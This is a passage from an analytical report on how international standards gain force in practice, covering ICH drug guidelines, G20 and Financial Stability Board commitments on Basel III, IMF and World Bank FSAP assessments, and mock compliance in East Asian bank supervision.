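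These figures are invented, and they don't account for the possibility that the company's method is faster. If it would bring the drug to market six months sooner, that would be worth another $150 million, and departing from the guideline would be the better choice. Guidelines that lag behind trial methods are therefore likely to lose some of their force. Annex 2 partly addresses this problem. A sponsor that wants to take consent by video can now cite an ICH text, whereas before it had to persuade each regulator without one.

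C can also be negative. One of the ICH's purposes is to spare companies duplicate trials, and a company that runs a single trial to a standard accepted in the United States, the European Union and Japan doesn't have to pay for three. Industry associations helped write the guidelines partly for this reason. Some of the conformity would therefore probably continue without any threat of delay.

### Guidance, "appropriate account" and a compulsory file format

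Legislators have given ICH texts at least three degrees of legal force. The weakest is that of ordinary FDA guidance, which is the status of E6(R3) in the United States. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models work similarly, since a developer may follow a code of practice or show compliance another way.

European law goes further for clinical trials. Article 47 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) obliges sponsors and investigators to follow the trial protocol and the principles of good clinical practice, and to "take appropriate account" of the ICH guidelines on the subject. They must therefore consider the guidelines but are not bound to follow their details. A sponsor that ignored E6 altogether would seem to break the law, but one that considered it and had a sound reason to depart from it probably would not. Because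 the article names no particular version, a new ICH edition can change what sponsors must consider without a vote in the European Parliament.

E6 also has force in Europe because every trial needs authorisation. Under the European Union's regulation, the protocol must include a statement that the trial will comply with the principles of good clinical practice. Member states must set penalties for breaches, including those of the rules on participant safety. When a company applies to run a trial in the EU and cites an earlier trial from outside it, the earlier trial must have met at least equivalent requirements, so European rules also affect trials on other continents.

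Where the regulation and an ICH guideline conflict, the regulation takes precedence. For example, E6 provided for a progress report that the regulation does not mention, and in *Questions Answers Clinical Trials Regulation EU No 536/2014* (2023) the European Commission told authorities not to request it and sponsors not to submit it. European law thus gives E6 more force than American guidance has, but also limits what regulators can demand based on it.

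ICH standards have the most force over the layout of an application. In 2000 the ICH agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard structure for a company's application file, and an electronic version, the eCTD, followed. In 2012 Congress required companies to submit drug applications in whatever electronic format the FDA specifies in guidance, beginning no earlier than 24 months after the final guidance. FDA guidance is usually not binding, but FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014) explains that guidance on this requirement is. The FDA will not accept an application in the wrong format for review unless it has granted an exemption or a waiver.

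On 5 May 2017, the FDA began requiring the eCTD for applications to market a drug, and a year later it extended the requirement to most commercial applications to begin trials. But it relaxed the rule under pressure from industry. Suppliers of packaging materials file their own technical dossiers with the FDA, which postponed their deadline three times before exempting them in February 2020, according to the revision history in its *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024).

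File formats are better suited to being made mandatory than trial methods are. Software can check whether a file has the right structure, and companies rarely have a scientific reason to prefer a different structure. How closely a trial should be monitored depends on its risks, so a rigid rule would sometimes make trials worse.

### Membership as pressure on regulators

The power to approve drugs puts pressure on companies, but it does not make a regulator adopt ICH guidelines. The ICH encourages adoption by attaching conditions to membership, and it sorts its guidelines into three tiers.

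| Tier | Guidelines | When a regulator must implement them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 (how long a medicine keeps), Q7 (manufacture of active ingredients), E6 | Before joining |
| 2 | E2A, E2B and E2D (safety reports), M1 (medical terminology), M4 (Common Technical Document) | Within five years of joining, under a plan with milestones |
| 3 | All the others | As soon as possible |

An applicant must also have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts to working groups, according to Lindström-Gommers. In return, it can vote and appoint experts to the groups that draft new guidelines.

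A seat on the Management Committee is a further reward for implementing guidelines, because the committee recommends which topics the ICH takes up and only a few of its seats are open to election. Eglovitch reported that the ICH used its 2024 implementation survey to check which newer members qualified to stand for election that June. Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, said after winning a seat that it would have a louder voice in setting guidelines, according to Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee*.

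The regulators of Nigeria and South Africa had both implemented Q1 and the previous version of E6 by the 2024 survey, when they were still observers. They became members in November 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH* notice on that meeting. One would expect this order if membership were an incentive, though both regulators may have wanted modern trial and manufacturing rules anyway. The incentive is also uneven. The European Commission, the FDA and the Japanese authorities, as founders, hold permanent seats on the Management Committee, as do the Canadian and Swiss regulators, so none of them can lose an election by implementing too little.

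### What the 2024 survey measured

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British research group owned by the data company Clarivate, ran the survey for the ICH. The survey covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. The centre approached 19 regulators, all of which took part, and 26 companies also did, or 70% of those invited. Regulators said whether they had implemented each guideline and whether they adhered to it in practice, and companies gave their view of the same regulators.

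The ten newer members among the regulators had implemented between 40% and 100% of the Tier 2 guidelines, and nine of them had implemented at least 80%. Their Tier 3 implementation varied more, from 5% to 95%, with three regulators below half. According to GMP Publishing's *ICH* notice on the survey, which is also the source of these figures, overall Tier 2 implementation rose from 47% in 2019 to 73% in 2024, and Tier 3 rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024. Brazil, China and Turkey accounted for most of the rise in Tier 3.

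The overall figures cannot be simple averages for the ten newer members. Seven regulators were at no more than 95%, two were below 50% and one was at 5%, so the Tier 3 average would be under 77%, rather than the 79% given. The 79% probably describes a smaller group that took part in both rounds. It is evidence that some regulators have caught up, but overstates the progress of the newer members as a whole.

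More surprisingly, the five founding and standing members had implemented 86% to 100% of a selected set of Tier 3 guidelines but adhered to only 28% to 86% of them. The set was apparently small, so one guideline could change a regulator's score substantially. The lowest-scoring guidelines also dated from 2022, and regulators may not yet have had many occasions to apply them. Still, the gap shows that regulators that lead the ICH can adopt a guideline well before they follow it. The EMA's summary, that European authorities "adequately implement and adhere to ICH guidelines," omits this gap.

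Self-declaration is good evidence of whether a regulator has published a guideline, because anyone can check, but weaker evidence that the regulator has kept the content intact. RAPS's *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* reported that in the 2019 survey, all the regulators that had modified guidelines judged their own changes to be justified. The companies' answers are a useful check, and they mostly agreed with the regulators'. But the companies in the 2021 round were mostly global firms, and all developed new drugs, so a local maker of generic medicines might describe the same regulator differently. The surveys also measure only what regulators do, not whether companies run their trials as E6 recommends, which only inspections of trial sites could establish.

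### Q12 and the limits of domestic law

Q12 covers changes that a company makes after a medicine is approved, such as replacing a machine or a supplier. Many of these changes need the regulator's permission, and a single change can take years for a medicine sold in dozens of countries. Under the guideline, the company and the regulator can agree in advance on the product's "established conditions", the features that the company may not alter without involving the regulator. The company can then change other features under its own quality system.

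European legislation already had its own categories for such changes, and regulators could not override legislation by adopting a guideline. The draft of Q12 therefore let members adopt only parts of it. Pink Sheet's *EU Pharma Slams ICH Proposal For Selective Adoption Of Quality Guideline* called the proposal unprecedented and reported that European industry associations objected strongly. A guideline that each region adopts in part is much less useful to a global company than a uniform one. The ICH nevertheless adopted Q12 in November 2019 without resolving its conflict with European law.

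Regulators have been slow to implement Q12. Four were still implementing it in 2021, according to *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021), and in 2024 it was among the guidelines that newer members had implemented least. *Global Adoption Status and Implementation of ICH Guidelines Q12, Q2(R2), and Q14* (Lohani) also described its implementation as slow worldwide in 2024. Domestic law is probably not the only cause, since regulators slow to adopt other guidelines have also cited a lack of staff and a poor understanding of the text. The Egyptian Drug Authority, by contrast, adopted Q12 with the rest of the quality series in 2026.

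Q12 also differs from E6 in that its main obligations fall on regulators, so approval power cannot enforce it. A regulator can hold up a company that refuses to do the additional work E6 calls for, but a company has no comparable way to make a regulator give up some control, which is what Q12 calls for.

### When approval power is enough

Approval power gives the guidelines force only if the regulator can keep a product off the market and the applicant bears the cost of waiting. If a firm can keep selling while the agency decides, as the paper mill can keep operating, much of the pressure to comply disappears. Approval must also be worth much more to the firm than it would save by departing from the guidelines. This is true of most new drugs from large companies, but less so of products with small markets.

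Approval power gives a guideline force only if the legal test for approval leaves the regulator some discretion. If a statute listed exactly what evidence was sufficient, a company could meet the list and ignore the guidance. Domestic law must also be compatible with the guideline, as European law was with most of E6 but not with parts of Q12. Finally, the regulator needs enough expert staff to judge applications against the guideline, or implementation will go no further than publishing documents.

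The pressure weakens once the regulator has approved the product. Public Citizen's staff told Parrillo that compliance with FDA guidance becomes a serious problem then. A large company that expects to submit more drugs still has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, but a company with a single product has less. Guidelines on trials and applications are therefore more likely to bind companies than guidelines on conduct after approval, unless a regulator enforces those with inspections and penalties.

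## G20 endorsement and the obligations of Financial Stability Board membership

Regulators who agree on a standard in Basel can't promise that their finance ministries will support it or that their legislatures will pass it. Heads of government have more influence over both. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2008, G20 leaders have endorsed the main financial standards at their summits. In April 2009 they also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates these standards and monitors their implementation. Although endorsement does not make a standard law, it turns an agreement between regulators into a public promise by governments, often with a deadline.

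### Basel III at the Seoul summit

In September 2010 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee announced the main capital ratios of Basel III. The G20 leaders endorsed the accord in Seoul that November. They promised to write it into national laws and regulations, to start applying it on 1 January 2013 and to finish phasing it in by 1 January 2019. The Committee published the full text in December, after the leaders had committed to this timetable.

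After Seoul, a finance minister who wanted to weaken the accord had to contradict a promise by his or her own head of government. In a parliamentary system, the government usually also has the votes to pass the necessary law. An American president's promise is weaker because he cannot commit Congress. G20 communiqués also mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). Officials therefore had to prepare progress reports for one meeting after another.

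China and Switzerland began applying Basel III on the agreed date. The European Union and the largest American banks started a year late, in January 2014, and most other American banks followed in 2015. The G20 promise had less effect on the content of the rules than on their timing. The leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom all endorsed the accord in Seoul, but the EU later weakened it.

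### What members of the FSB commit to

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators, the standard-setting committees and international organisations. The presence of finance ministries distinguishes it from the Basel Committee, since these ministries usually draft financial legislation. Its members have made four commitments, which the FSB's *Leading by Example* lists:

- to implement international financial standards
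- to undergo an assessment every five years under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's financial system
- to disclose how far they adhere to the standards, notably by publishing the detailed assessments
- to undergo periodic peer reviews

The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes the peer reviews as "an obligation of membership". But under the FSB's Charter, its activities and decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations", so the obligation is political. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair who led its 2025 review, wrote that the organisation respects each jurisdiction's independence to decide when and how to implement a recommendation. It nevertheless expects members to follow through, because they consented to every recommendation. No member has lost its seat for failing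 to implement a standard.

Members are sometimes late even with the procedural commitments. In May 2024, 10 of the 25 member jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, had last received an FSAP report more than five years earlier. Six of the ten were due to complete a new assessment that year, so most were late rather than refusing. But an assessment is far easier to arrange than a new banking law, so these delays are a bad sign for commitments that require legislation.

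### How a peer review runs

The FSB conducts two kinds of peer review. A thematic review compares how all members have implemented one standard, while a country review examines a few topics in one jurisdiction, often following up on that jurisdiction's FSAP. For a thematic review, the FSB publishes terms of reference and sends national authorities a questionnaire, as FF News' *FSB launches second peer review on resolution regimes* describes. A team of officials from member authorities and international bodies drafts a report from the answers. The FSB's committee on standards implementation discusses the draft with the members under review, and the Plenary, the FSB's decision-making body, approves the report for publication.

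The reviewers are colleagues of the people they review and will be reviewed themselves one day. This gives them expertise and access, but also a reason to be polite. Their recommendations can be very general. For example, the FSB reviewed how members oversee shadow banking, meaning lending by institutions other than banks. It found implementation at a "relatively early stage" and recommended that jurisdictions implement the framework in full, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board publishes thematic review*.

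Country reviews are also infrequent. The United States had its first in 2013 and will not have its second until 2027 at the earliest. Seven other members, including Japan and Australia, are in the same position. A government that breaks a promise just after a review may well have left office before the next one.

The process can be slow, as one rule on failing banks shows. An authority that takes over a failing bank may need temporary public money to keep it running, and the FSB issued guidance on this in 2016 and 2018. FSAP assessors found gaps in several members' arrangements as early as 2018, but the FSB did not monitor the rule comprehensively. After the bank failures of 2023, the FSB found that public funding was still difficult to use effectively. It did not publish a peer review until October 2026, and that review found that members still had work to do, according to the FSB's *Reports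 to the G20*.

### Pressure on countries outside the FSB

In January 2010 the FSB adopted a framework to encourage all countries to follow international standards. Its members would set an example by implementing the standards and accepting reviews, and would then press others to do the same. The FSB chose about 60 jurisdictions, mainly for their financial importance, and examined whether their regulators cooperated and exchanged information with foreign counterparts. It offered dialogue and technical help to those that fell short, and reserved the right to name any that refused to engage. Members could then take measures such as stricter supervision of business with those jurisdictions.

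In November 2011 the FSB named two non-cooperative jurisdictions, Libya and Venezuela. Libya was just emerging from a civil war, and neither country was an important financial centre. The FSB cannot itself restrict business with a country, and its members announced no joint restrictions on business with either country.

A list this short is hard to interpret. The threat of being listed may have persuaded other countries to cooperate, in which case it worked best on countries that never appeared on the list. But the FSB may also have named only countries that no member minded offending. The exercise covered cooperation between regulators, which burdens a government much less than higher capital requirements do, so it is weak evidence that similar pressure could spread a standard like Basel III.

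### What the FSB found in October 2025

By 2025 governments were worried that commitment to the reforms was weakening, and South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, asked the FSB to review 15 years of monitoring. In its interim report, the FSB concluded that full, timely and consistent implementation "has not been completely achieved". Progress varied widely between reforms.

| Reform | Progress by 2025 | Main gaps |
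|---|---|---|
| Basel III, 2010 standards | Members have adopted most of them | Many members adopted them well after the deadline |
| Basel III, 2017 standards | Most members have final rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Market risk; the United States and the United Kingdom |
| Banks "too big to fail" | The FSB lists 29 or 30 such banks each year, and members apply extra requirements to them | Brazil has not issued the requirement for additional loss-absorbing debt and capital |
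| Resolution (handling a failing firm without a bail-out) | Well ahead for banks | Public funding, imposing losses on creditors across borders, insurers and clearing houses |
| Pay | Banks are ahead of other firms | Insurers and asset managers |
| Non-bank finance | Uneven | Funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell |
| Derivatives traded off exchanges | Largely complete | Regulators' use of the trading data they collect |
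| Other post-crisis reforms | Well advanced | A common identifier for firms; commodity markets |

Members have also been slow to adopt the FSB's newer recommendations on crypto-assets. In 2025, an FSB peer review listed in the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" in their adoption.

Counting countries can understate these gaps, because the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not yet implemented the 2017 Basel standards, hold a large share of the world's bank assets. Türkiye also had no final rules on the standards, but its banking market is far smaller. Several other members had narrower gaps. Mexico, for example, had not published a draft rule on the output floor, and India had taken no steps on the standardised approach to credit risk.

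The FSB's judgement of the earlier Basel standards has also become harsher. In 2019 it told the G20 that adoption of the core elements of Basel III had generally been timely, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report*. In 2025 it reported that members had in many cases adopted the 2010 standards well after the original deadlines. The two statements may cover somewhat different sets of rules, but they give quite different impressions of how promptly members acted.

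The interim report is limited evidence. Quarles and four senior officials, three of them from national authorities, relied on existing reports and did no new monitoring. Much of the information on resolution came from members' self-assessments. The FSB had devised methods for assessing compliance with its resolution standard, for banks in 2016 and for insurers in 2020, but nobody had used them. For clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, the group could find no source that gave assurance about how far members had implemented the standard. These weaknesses probably make the report's findings too favourable, since authorities have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

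Quarles left the reasons for poor implementation to a later report. When the FSB (2025) appointed him, it expected this final report to assess its monitoring tools and recommend improvements. In October 2026 the FSB published the second report, which it summarises as covering how its process for developing policy can help improve implementation. This moves part of the remedy from monitoring to policy development. Better monitoring can reveal that a member has not adopted a recommendation, but if the recommendation suited few countries when the FSB wrote it, closer monitoring will mostly produce more reports of failure.

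### Endorsement and the crisis as rival explanations

In its communiqués, the G20 had acknowledged all of the main reforms in the interim report, so whether a reform had the leaders' backing can't explain why some progressed further than others. A standard can also spread without that backing, as Basel I did long before the G20 leaders first met in 2008.

The 2010 and 2017 Basel III standards offer the closest comparison. The Basel Committee wrote both and monitored them under the same programme, and the G20 supported both. Members adopted most of the 2010 standards, but several were still working on the 2017 standards almost three years after the January 2023 deadline. The main difference was the time since the crisis. In 2010 governments had recently rescued banks with public money and voters were angry about it, so ministers took little political risk by imposing higher capital requirements.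 By the 2020s that risk had grown, which raised C in the cost test, while the penalty for breaking a promise to the G20 was much the same as before.

The FSB suggests that closeness to the crisis may have spurred implementation, since the reforms agreed soonest after it generally have the highest implementation rates. It also mentions the pandemic, which diverted regulators' attention. The 2017 standards were probably also harder to adopt, because they limited the internal models on which large banks relied. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the crisis, but it shows that G20 endorsement alone did not ensure implementation.

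Derivatives reform moved quickly by international standards, but G20 endorsement is not the only possible explanation. In September 2009 the G20 leaders agreed in Pittsburgh that clearing houses should handle all standardised derivatives by the end of 2012. Most members missed the deadline, but the reform is now largely complete. American legislators had strong reasons of their own to act after the insurer AIG nearly collapsed under its derivatives losses, and Congress passed its own version of the requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Once the largest market had clearing rules, other countries had more reason to adopt them.

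G20 leaders launched a plan for cheaper and faster cross-border payments in 2020, with targets for 2027 but no comparable crisis behind it. By 2025 the FSB thought it unlikely that the world would meet those targets, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes consolidated progress report*. The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border payments* (2026) still called for action by national authorities and private firms. The lack of a crisis explains only part of the slow progress, because the plan also depends on payment companies and banks, which made no promise at the summit.

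Switzerland is better evidence for the crisis explanation because it is a single country and the standard stayed the same. The G20 endorsed the FSB's resolution standard in 2011, but the Swiss authorities began a major reform of their regime only after Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, failed in 2023. Quarles's group called it "far from ideal" for a country to need a major crisis before it acts.

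Yet crises do not always produce compliance. Ho's study of Basel I found that countries with a past banking crisis were less likely to implement it. In July 2023, a few months after several American banks failed, American agencies proposed the final Basel III rules, but the proposal still collapsed. A crisis seems to promote compliance most when it hits the countries that write the standards, is severe enough to make voters demand stricter rules, and has causes that the standard plausibly addresses. The 2023 failures were much smaller than those of 2008, and critics could argue that they had more to do with weak supervision and sudden withdrawals than with the problems the proposed capital rules addressed.

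Most plausibly, the crisis created the will to regulate and the G20 summits directed it towards common standards and deadlines. That would still be a contribution, because a government worries less about putting its own banks at a disadvantage when its rivals promise the same reforms at the same time. But the summits' effect is hard to measure, because G20 leaders began meeting in November 2008 in response to the crisis, so strong endorsement arrived together with strong domestic demand for reform.

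### When a summit promise carries weight

For a G20 endorsement to be effective, leaders must control what the standard requires. They can instruct a finance ministry and often win parliament's support, but they have less power over an independent regulator, an opposition-controlled legislature or a private payment company. The reform also needs enough domestic support to continue after the summit, because legislation usually takes years and the leaders who made the promise may have left office before it passes.

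The standard has to be precise enough for others to see when a government fails to meet it. Anyone could see that the European Union and the United States missed the January 2013 deadline. The FSB's resolution standard is much broader and leaves members wide discretion. Without a single formal assessment of compliance, a government could claim to have met it with little risk of being contradicted. Regular outside assessment can partly make up for this vagueness if the assessors examine the whole standard and return soon enough to affect the government that made the promise.

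The leaders must also keep wanting the reform. RTP's *Conselho de Estabilidade Financeira propõe modernizar supervisão dos bancos* (2026) reported that the FSB proposed eight principles for modernising financial regulation and supervision in October 2026, after some countries complained that capital and liquidity requirements were holding back growth. The FSB presents the principles as a way to keep regulation effective and efficient. But because the FSB takes requests from the G20, it will find it hard to press members to finish a reform if their governments have come to see it as a burden.

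## IMF and World Bank assessments

Unlike the FSB, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can lend to governments that are short of foreign currency, and it has a founding treaty, which obliges members to consult it on their economic policies. Since 1999, the IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development, have also examined how countries supervise their banks and markets. They mostly use standards written by other bodies, including the Basel Committee and IOSCO.

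### From the Asian crisis to the FSAP

After Mexico's financial crisis of 1994, the G7 governments blamed much of it on a lack of timely data about the country's finances. The IMF responded in 1996 with a standard for publishing economic data. Thailand was posting its figures under this standard by that September, Walter notes, but its currency still collapsed the following July. As the crisis spread to Indonesia and South Korea, Western officials came to blame weak bank supervision and cronyism. According to a 2009 review for the IMF, Latin America's crises of the 1980s had grown out of macroeconomic imbalances, whereas those of the 1990s began largely in the financial sector.

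The Basel Committee published its 25 Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision in September 1997, so the IMF did not have to write its own standard for bank supervision. Unlike the Basel capital accords, the Core Principles, which now number 29, describe what a good supervisor does, from licensing banks to inspecting them. Only one of them concerns minimum capital. IOSCO's Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation, published in 1998 and now containing 38 principles, does the same for securities regulators.

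In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) and began writing Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs), each of which summarises how far a country meets one standard. According to Walter, 91 countries had completed 410 ROSCs and published 292 of them by May 2003.

### How an assessment runs

The country and the assessors first agree on the scope, including which standards to assess in full. The assessors send questionnaires at least two months before their visit, and the authorities grade themselves against the chosen standards, ideally a month or two before the visit. An IMF team of at least five or six people then visits for about two weeks, or visits twice for a country's first FSAP. In developing and emerging economies, a World Bank team of similar size joins them. The assessors test how banks would cope with a severe recession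 and meet supervisors, bankers and trade associations. One or two specialists usually handle each standard, according to the IMF's guide for national authorities, *Financial Sector Assessment Program*.

These specialists give the country one of four grades on each principle. The grades have different names in the two standards, but the scales are similar.

| Basel Core Principles | IOSCO Principles | Rough meaning |
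|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Fully implemented | No significant gaps |
| Largely compliant | Broadly implemented | Minor shortcomings |
| Materially non-compliant | Partly implemented | Serious shortcomings, even if formal rules exist |
| Non-compliant | Not implemented | Little or no real implementation |

At the end of the visit, the team gives the authorities a confidential summary of its findings, called an aide-mémoire. The authorities can comment on this summary and on the detailed grading to correct errors or add context. They do not get to comment on the main report, the Financial System Stability Assessment, before it goes to the IMF's Executive Board, but they can have factual mistakes corrected afterwards. In 2021 the Board welcomed the addition of a section for the authorities' views, according to the IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 21/46-1* (2022).

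### What is mandatory and what a country may keep private

At first, every FSAP assessment was voluntary. In 2010, after the global financial crisis, the IMF made stability assessments mandatory for 25 jurisdictions, which covered almost 90% of the global financial system, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 10/357*. It expanded the list to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in 2021. Under the 2021 rules, 33 jurisdictions must have an assessment every five years and 15 every ten, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. (These figures add up to 48, not 47, and the IMF does not explain the discrepancy.) FSB members have promised to undergo an assessment every five years regardless of these rules.

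Only the stability assessment is mandatory, so a country on the list can still decline to be formally graded against the Core Principles or IOSCO's Principles.

| Part of the FSAP | Must the country accept it? | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stability assessment | Yes, if it is on the list of 47 | Expected, but the country may refuse |
| Grading against a standard | No | Voluntary |
| Technical notes on particular topics | Depends on the agreed scope | Voluntary |
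| Aide-mémoire | Part of every FSAP | Confidential |

The IMF (2021) reported that it was conducting 12 to 14 financial sector assessments a year, more than half of them voluntary. In the 2025 round, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan requested theirs, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*.

### Surveillance, loan conditions and technical assistance

An unfavourable assessment can put pressure on a government in several ways, some much stronger than others. The mildest is surveillance under Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, which provides for regular reviews of each member's economy. The treaty obliges a listed country to undergo the assessment but not to follow its recommendations. Later Article IV teams must check whether the country has followed them and report to the Executive Board.

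Canada had an FSAP in 2019 and another in 2025. The IMF's *Canada Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) lists 16 key recommendations from 2019, of which Canada had fully implemented one, partly implemented eleven and not implemented four. Federal and provincial agencies had started to discuss risks to the whole financial system in a joint committee, and securities regulators had adopted new rules on derivatives. Neither change is clear evidence of the IMF's influence. Derivatives reform, for example, was also a G20 commitment. In 2021 the IMF's Board concluded that countries had implemented most FSAP recommendations, which is true of Canada only if partial implementation counts.

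Loan conditions are much stronger because the IMF pays out a loan in instalments and can withhold the next one if the government misses a condition. South Korea borrowed about $21 billion in December 1997. Its government had already proposed merging the supervision of banks, securities firms and insurers, but the bill had stalled in parliament that November. The loan programme called for the reform, parliament passed it before the end of December, and the new supervisory commission opened in April 1998. The government seems to have needed the loan programme to get its own reform through parliament.

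This pressure ends with the loan, which South Korea repaid early, in 2001. Stronger formal supervision also did not prevent lenient decisions. Walter describes how the Korean authorities let banks expand rapidly into credit cards and other consumer lending to rebuild their profits, and a new wave of bad loans followed.

The IMF also tried to reward compliance before a crisis. In 1999 it created a credit line for countries with sound policies, and it considered their observance of standards when deciding which ones qualified. No country ever used the credit line, and it lapsed in 2003.

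Technical assistance makes it easier to comply with a standard, rather than raising the penalty for departing from it. Experts from the IMF or the World Bank help draft laws or train bank examiners, often to fix problems that an FSAP has found. Rwanda had an FSAP in 2005, drew up a programme of financial reform with donors' help and had new laws on its central bank and commercial banks by 2008. A government that asks for such help probably wants the reform already, so Rwanda's case is weak evidence of how an assessment affects an unwilling government.

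### Canada's freedom to refuse

An assessment has little power to force changes on a rich country that does not borrow from the IMF, as Canada's response in 2025 shows. The assessors thought well of Canada's financial system and placed the country at the forefront of implementing Basel III. But they wanted its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), to have more independence and more control over its budget, which the finance minister must approve. The authorities replied that this was "not feasible within the Canadian system of Parliamentary democracy". They also rejected a joint federal and provincial body with power to act on systemic risks as impractical, and mandatory harmonisation of deposit insurance as unrealistic.

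In 2019, the IMF had already called for more autonomy for OSFI, and Canada had not acted. This second refusal had no visible consequence. The Executive Board concluded the assessment in July 2025 without a formal discussion.

The law firm Torys went further than the government, urging the authorities in *IMF publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada* (2025) to reject three recommendations. One concerned OSFI's legal mandate, which requires it to protect depositors with "due regard" to the need for banks to compete and take reasonable risks. The IMF wanted the law to make safety and soundness the primary objective and to clarify or drop the reference to competition. Torys replied that depositors already come first, that legislators had debated the wording carefully in the 1990s, and that no Canadian-incorporated financial institution had failed in the nearly 30 years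 since. That record is impressive, but luck may explain part of it, since the IMF also points to Canada's historically mild credit cycles.

Torys pointed out that OSFI's staff had grown from 741 in March 2019 to 1,315 in March 2024. This is good evidence that ministers have not kept OSFI short of money so far, but a future minister might be less generous, and the IMF found that only five people handled all of OSFI's work on banks' internal models.

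The third dispute is over a bank's deals with related parties, such as its directors or major shareholders. The Core Principles allow these deals on ordinary commercial terms, whereas Canadian law bans them unless it expressly permits them. Torys therefore argued that Canada's rules might be stricter than the international standard. The IMF objected that Canada's definition of a related party was much narrower and that OSFI did not routinely monitor the deals. Both could be right, since a strict ban achieves little if it covers too few people. The authorities defended their system but promised to reflect on the advice.

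Canada could easily refuse because it needed no loan and its banks held capital well above the minimum. A few critical paragraphs in a largely favourable report were unlikely to hurt it, whereas changing the powers of ministers or provinces would have been politically difficult.

### Do good grades mean sound banks?

Governments would have more reason to seek good grades if countries with better grades also had safer banks. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011) tested for this link in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, using data on over 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They combined each country's grades on the Core Principles into an index of compliance and compared it with the riskiness of the country's banks.

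Their measure of risk was the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-score shows how far a bank's profits would have to fall, in standard deviations, to wipe out its capital. For example, a bank that earns 1% on its assets, has capital worth 9% of them and has a standard deviation of returns of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 9) ÷ 2, or 5. If its returns were twice as volatile, it would score 2.5 and be much closer to failure.

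Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust association between compliance and Z-scores, for either the overall index or its components. They also found none when they calculated a Z-score for each country's whole banking system. The result carries extra weight because the two economists worked at the World Bank and the IMF, which had no incentive to find that their own grades predicted little.

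Supervision may still be useful despite this result. A country with risky banks may work harder on its supervision, which would hide any benefit in a comparison between countries. Z-scores also rely on reported profits and capital, and weak supervisors may let banks overstate both. An earlier study by the same economists with Thierry Tressel used Moody's ratings of banks' financial strength instead, and found that banks had better ratings in countries that complied with the principles on reporting and disclosure. At most, then, some of the grades seem to be related to soundness, and the relationship depends on the measure of soundness.

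A further possibility is that the grades recorded what the rules required, while supervisors did something else.

### Mock compliance in East Asia

In *Governing finance*, Walter uses the term "mock compliance" for cases where a government formally adopts a standard but does not enforce it. He found varying degrees of it in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian crisis. Foreign pressure made it hard for governments to refuse openly, but real compliance was also hard because many banks were short of capital and many of their corporate borrowers were in trouble. Governments avoided both problems by adopting the rules and quietly relaxing them.

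His 2004 paper predicts that this will happen when compliance is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Publishing economic data is cheap and easy to verify, and eight of the nine eligible East Asian economies had joined the IMF's data standard by the end of 2003. Bank capital, by contrast, meets both conditions. Official capital ratios in the region looked healthy by early 2002, but Moody's was less positive about the banks' overall strength.

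| Country | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's average rating for financial strength, March 2003 (A is best, E worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

The ratings cover more than capital, so they don't prove that the ratios were false. Better evidence comes from Thai Danu Bank, whose parent, DBS, was based in Singapore. Singapore's regulator made DBS disclose the Thai bank's finances under Singapore's rules. Thai Danu's bad loans would have been about five times as high, and it would have been technically insolvent, although it had positive net assets under Thai rules. One reason was that Thailand allowed banks to reclassify some troubled loans as healthy as soon as they renegotiated the terms.

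A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. It reports $4 billion of bad loans and has set aside half that amount to cover losses. If stricter rules raised its reported bad loans to $20 billion, it would have to set aside another $8 billion to keep the same coverage. Its capital would drop to $4 billion and its ratio to about 4%, half the Basel minimum, without any change in the loans themselves.

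Walter accepts that this leniency may have been the only workable policy, since strict enforcement would have forced governments to close or rescue many banks at once. Singapore and Hong Kong, whose banks were healthier, required a capital ratio of 12%. Richard Carney (2011) studied corporate governance rather than bank capital in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, and also concluded that companies and governments in the region generally feigned compliance with international standards.

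### Why assessors missed it, and whether they still do

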